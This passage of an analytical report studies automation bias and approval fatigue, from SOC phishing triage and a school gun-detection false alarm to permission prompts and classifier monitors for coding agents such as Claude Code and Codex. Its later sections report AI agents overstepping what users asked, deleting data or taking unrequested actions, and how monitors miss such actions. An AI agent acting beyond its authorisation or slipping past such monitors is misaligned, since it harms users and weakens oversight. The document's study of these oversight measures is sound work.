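The agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%. This is strong evidence of automation bias among security professionals, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. "Malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on accuracy, and analysts who saw them spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. This fits Bono's conclusion that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

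In the actual product, the agent closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono estimated this effect by counting only the analysts' work on flagged emails. By this measure, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. The figure falls to 3.1 if a fifth of reported emails are malicious, the agent flags 80% of the malicious ones, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from having fewer emails to review.

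The trial's figures suggest that having analysts also check the emails the agent marked harmless would help more than Bono argues. Bono expects little benefit because analysts mostly agree with the agent. If the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails, analysts who review only flagged emails catch 88% of the 80, or about 70. If they also review the emails marked harmless, they catch 54% of the remaining 20, or about 11 more. That brings the total to 81 of the 100, close to the 79% that the group without AI caught overall.

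If malicious emails were as common as in Microsoft's collection, analysts would have to check about 750 more emails to make those 11 extra catches, and would wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones. Each check took just under two minutes (the paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes), so the extra work comes to about 22 hours, or two hours per malicious email found. An organisation has to decide whether stopping one more phishing email justifies that time. If the agent were as accurate as it was on the 93 emails, analysts would have no missed malicious emails to find.

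Bono reports no statistically significant loss of detection when the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails. But the estimated loss was 4 percentage points, and the paper gives 3 points as an example of an acceptable margin. The trial had about 55 people per group, too few to rule out a loss that a security team would care about.

### What analysts ask a language model

When analysts can choose how to use AI, they seldom ask it for a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks, and more than half did first-line triage. They took part voluntarily and used the model during live investigations, mostly in exchanges of one to three questions.

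About 31% of analysts' queries concerned commands, such as asking what a line of code found on a suspicious computer would do. This figure includes requests to write commands as well as explain them, so it is not an exact measure of how often analysts wanted an explanation. Another 22% asked for help writing or editing text. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% asked for a direct answer. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* says that analysts preferred evidence and context they could use to make their own decisions.

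The setup probably discouraged requests for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. An analyst who asked whether an alert was a real attack would often have had to leave out the evidence needed to answer. Analysts may ask for verdicts far more often if the assistant can search the logs itself.

A few heavy users sent a large share of the queries, so the totals reflect their habits more than a typical analyst's. Singh and colleagues described how analysts used GPT-4 but did not assess whether its answers were correct or whether they improved decisions. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data, which could show whether analysts come to rely on the model more.

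Interviews point to two concerns that query logs cannot capture. Over-reliance on AI was a central worry among the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a researcher's 32 interviews, which found that AI reduced the number of alerts but gave people confidence scores and explanations to interpret instead. If so, analysts could still become fatigued even with fewer alerts.

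### An agent in a university SOC

Newer systems can look up the evidence themselves. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the SOC of a large US university, where two of them worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. Most of their coworkers there were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers saw that analysts spent much of each shift copying details from one system into another, and built an agent to do this part of the job.

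The agent reads an alert, checks whether outside addresses have a bad reputation, finds which computer contacted them and identifies its owner. It then drafts a report in the format analysts already used. It can only read data, so it cannot block an account or change a system, and a person still closes the alert. Analysts can rewrite its instructions to suit their routines. The researchers later added screenshots of each lookup so analysts could check the evidence without repeating it.

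In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose whether to use the agent. They reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The reuse rate shows that analysts found the output convenient, but it would also be high if they had stopped checking it. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts trusted the agent more as they adapted it, but did not test whether the extra trust was deserved.

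The time saving is based on analysts' own estimates of how long the same work took by hand. Such estimates may be inaccurate, since Microsoft's novices overestimated their time saving about sevenfold. The study had no control group because the researchers judged that a controlled experiment would disrupt the SOC. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, so they may have picked the ones it handled well.

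Banstola and colleagues point out that a failed run wastes an investigation but cannot damage the university's systems. If an analyst accepted a report that wrongly dismissed an attack, the harm would be greater. A reuse rate does not measure how often analysts accept such reports.

### Finding the alerts that an agent wrongly closed

The reliability of a reported miss rate, such as the one for the AACT triage system, depends on how the researchers looked for misses. If they counted only attacks that were discovered later, they would overlook any that remained undiscovered. Checking a random sample of closed alerts avoids this problem but works much better for some alerts than for others.

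Random sampling finds missed threats more easily among reported phishing emails because many of them are malicious. If the proportion of malicious emails matched that in Microsoft's collection and an agent caught 80% of them, about 2.7% of the emails it closed would be malicious, and a random sample of 300 closed emails would contain about eight. If 0.01% of network alerts were real, an agent with the same catch rate would close about one real alert in every 50,000, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none.

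The person who checks the sample should not see the agent's verdicts. In Bono's trial, analysts caught 83% of the wrongly marked emails when they saw no verdict and 54% when they saw one. At those rates, a checker would find six or seven of the eight malicious emails without the verdicts and about four with them, so an audit that displayed the verdicts would make the agent look considerably safer than it was.

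Companies that sell security tools also publish figures about analysts' workload. Bono and colleagues cite a 2023 report from one of them, Vectra AI, for the claim that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Even if accurate, this figure does not show how many of those incidents were attacks or whether analysts would have caught more attacks with the company's product. A vendor also has an interest in making the backlog sound alarming. Banstola and colleagues observe that there is little documentation beyond marketing material on how commercial AI agents operate.

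### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland installed Omnilert, AI software that searches images from 7,000 security cameras for guns, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. If one guard could watch 20 cameras, the schools would need 350 guards at a time. The software makes monitoring on this scale affordable, but people still have to judge what it flags.

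On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. Omnilert's reviewers thought the bag looked like a gun and forwarded the image to school and police staff. According to the students' lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, three officials, including a police sergeant, recognised a bag of crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The system notified everyone who had received the alert that it had been cancelled.

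More than ten minutes later, the school's principal opened the original alert, took a screenshot and sent it to the police officer assigned to the school, who passed it on. Police sent officers at 7:21 pm. At least six cars arrived, and officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four teenagers but found no gun. These details come from the lawsuit, filed in November 2026, and no court has ruled on them.

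The school district's spokesperson initially said that the principal had not known about the cancellation. A state inspector later reached a similar conclusion, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which cites Ars Technica. In this account, the principal had seen the alert but missed the cancellation notice, and had received no training on the system. Her message said that the object might not be a weapon. The students' lawyers instead say that she overrode the cancellation.

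On either account, the officials were right to cancel the alert, but cancelling it did not block other routes to the police, and a screenshot of an alert does not show later changes to its status. The inspector recommended training staff twice a year, sending alerts to fewer people and using Omnilert's app, which would make a cancellation harder to miss. It would also be safer for the police to check an alert's current status before sending armed officers.

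In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The company also says it sends people anything that could be a gun because missing a real one is the worst outcome. But the harm from this false alarm went well beyond the time spent checking it, since police held four teenagers at gunpoint.

The state inspector found that 99% of the system's alerts in the county's schools were false, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The students' lawyer puts false positives at 12 a day, which across 7,000 cameras is about one per camera every 19 months. This is the base-rate problem again, since false alerts are rare on any one camera but real guns are rarer still. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating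 of 90%, which would have misled anyone who took it as the chance of a real gun.

The principal acted on an alert that others had already dismissed, so the case is better evidence of a failed handover than of alert fatigue, in which frequent false alerts lead staff to ignore them. It also does not show how well people working with camera software detect real guns. Reviewers can judge only what the software sends them. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

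### Measuring speed without detection

Security researchers have often measured time and the number of alerts removed, because software records both automatically, but they have seldom measured the share of real attacks that analysts catch. Bono's phishing trial could measure that share because experts had judged every email beforehand.

Ndichu and colleagues propose a measure of speed that at least counts the time people spend checking an AI system's work:

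net investigation velocity = manual time / (AI time + checking time + switching time + remaining manual time)

Suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to handle an alert manually. With an assistant, the analyst waits one minute for the result, checks it for three, loses half a minute switching between tools and spends another half-minute finishing the job. The velocity, manual time divided by assisted time, is 10/5, or 2. If the analyst stops checking, the assisted time falls to two minutes and the velocity rises to 5. A SOC that tracked only velocity would therefore record its largest improvement when its analysts stopped checking for the assistant's mistakes.

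## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent's permission prompt is an alert, and the developer who receives it must judge whether a command is safe. The command might install a package the project needs or delete a database that customers depend on. The monitor behind these prompts is usually a simple rule. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval by default before it ran commands or modified files, so harmless commands set off prompts as reliably as harmful ones.

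*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how rare harmful actions are, using an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission because they reached outside the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. A second AI system reviewed those 720 and rejected seven. If only those seven deserved rejection, a developer reviewing all 720 would have had about 100 harmless actions to approve for every harmful one to reject.

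Approval fatigue is alert fatigue from permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

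Even an attentive developer may not know what approving a prompt would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, since prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

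### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user can approve it or ask for changes before work begins. The contrast suggests that users consider plans rather than agreeing to whatever the agent proposes, but they may have stopped considering individual commands.

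Users who reject plans more often than commands may still be reading the commands, because people reject the two for different reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. A plan can reveal a poor approach before the agent has done anything dangerous, so a careful user might reject many plans and very few commands. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't.

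A high approval rate, like a high override rate in hospitals, is not by itself evidence of fatigue. If 1% of commands deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approves about 99%, a higher share than Claude Code's users. A change in the rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 93% approval rate in March. The higher figure in August could reflect growing fatigue, agents proposing fewer bad commands, or a change in who still used the prompts.

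Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention, although they rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about prompts. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. Many were therefore still reviewing requests, but saving their attention for the riskier ones.

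Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

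Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts.

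### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic used a seeded test to measure whether people detect dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

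The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in auto mode, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance alone would change the human figure by only about two percentage points.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A vigilance decrement would produce this pattern. The rarity of dangerous commands may have made them easier to miss from the start.

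The test did not report how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning they were both poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and reluctant to reject anything. In that case, telling them to be more suspicious would have helped them catch more dangerous commands, but they would also have interrupted harmless work much more often.

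### What human review would add

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked. The remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

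A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers' and classifier's mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught six, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people to recognise.

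Those six catches would take a lot of reviewing. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, people would have to review about 17,500 prompts for each additional dangerous command they stopped. At ten seconds a prompt, that is about 49 hours of work. They would also reject some harmless commands.

This calculation applies to reviewers who perform like the testers. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed would raise the combined share to 94%. Human review could therefore be worthwhile for a small number of important actions, if the reviewer has the time and information to judge them well.

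### How far the result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Its choice of commands also matters, because a classifier will look better on the kinds of danger its rules already cover. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

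Other tests show that the miss rate depends heavily on the cases. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the margin of error is about ten points, so this result is compatible with the later 11%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, which they attribute to the different workload.

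The figure for humans may not apply to ordinary work either. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so a developer whose own database was at risk might check commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one seeded command, so the study cannot show whether any individual's performance declined. The fall from 17% to 5% compares people who saw the command early with people who saw it late, and Anthropic does not report assigning the timing or session length at random. The same fall could occur if the two groups contained different kinds of tester. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, however many prompts they have already seen. If careful testers make up 60% of those tested early, the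 early average is 17%. If only hasty testers get through more than 50 prompts, the late average is 5%, although nobody has become less attentive. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign each tester to see the dangerous command as the tenth or the sixtieth prompt and count everyone assigned to each position.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant damage at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

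These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. For example, manual and auto mode could each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with severe harm. If the systems flagged all 63 in each mode, plus enough harmless sessions to bring the flagged totals to 1,000 for manual and 2,625 for auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though harm was equally common in both.

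Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic had advised in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the work in which mistakes do the most damage. The difference between the modes held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but users' choice of mode could have affected the results at every level. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count harm across all sessions.

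### The classifier decides first

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, run without review, and the classifier checks riskier ones first.

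The March version of the classifier worked in two stages. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second check, with more reasoning, re-examined the flagged actions and reduced that share to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate on the 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms, whereas many hospitals and SOCs accept more false alarms in order to miss less.

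Most blocks may still be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Bayes' rule implies that about five in six blocks would stop something harmless. But a blocked action normally goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent tries a safer approach. A false alarm then leads to a retry without needing a developer's attention, whereas in a SOC false alarms usually end up with a person.

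The classifier returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is a form of deferral, but the trigger is the agent's lack of progress, not an estimate of whether the user would judge the case better. Users have one clear advantage, since they know what they meant to authorise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Deferring to users when their consent is in doubt would make better use of this knowledge, though it would also bring back some prompts.

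OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, divides the work in a similar way. Codex acts freely inside its sandbox, and a separate AI agent reviews actions that would cross its boundary. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. The company warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

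OpenAI tested for unnecessary blocks by checking how often the reviewer approved actions that users had approved, which was 99.1% of the time. If some users were clicking without reading, agreement with them doesn't reliably show that an approval was right. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer blocked could be dangerous actions that a tired user had approved.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

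Automated approval leaves people with fewer prompts, and a larger share of them deserve attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether this helps. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or adding travel insurance.

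One group reviewed every action themselves. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that the participant had not requested. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it.

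| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model approves routine actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Removing routine prompts did not make people block more. In the second group, 70% of prompts concerned an unrequested action, yet people approved almost half of those actions. The third group did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted.

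All three groups in Yan's experiment blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Unrequested actions were common in Yan's experiment, the prompts described them in plain language, and participants spent only about two minutes making decisions. The harm was mostly mild, so some approvals may have been deliberate. For example, someone might have noticed the $12 charge for travel insurance and thought it reasonable. The experiment was too short to show whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue from building up over months.

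Agents can also ask for approval less often by having the user approve a plan instead of each step, as in systems that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Claude Code's users already exercise judgement over plans, rejecting 39% of them. But a plan cannot anticipate every command, so the system would still need an automated check on each step.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues (65%) also wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But for six of the seven types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt essential operations, reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did. Sending the most important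 decisions to a person protects these systems only if that person examines them. An organisation could check this by seeding dangerous commands among the prompts that remain.
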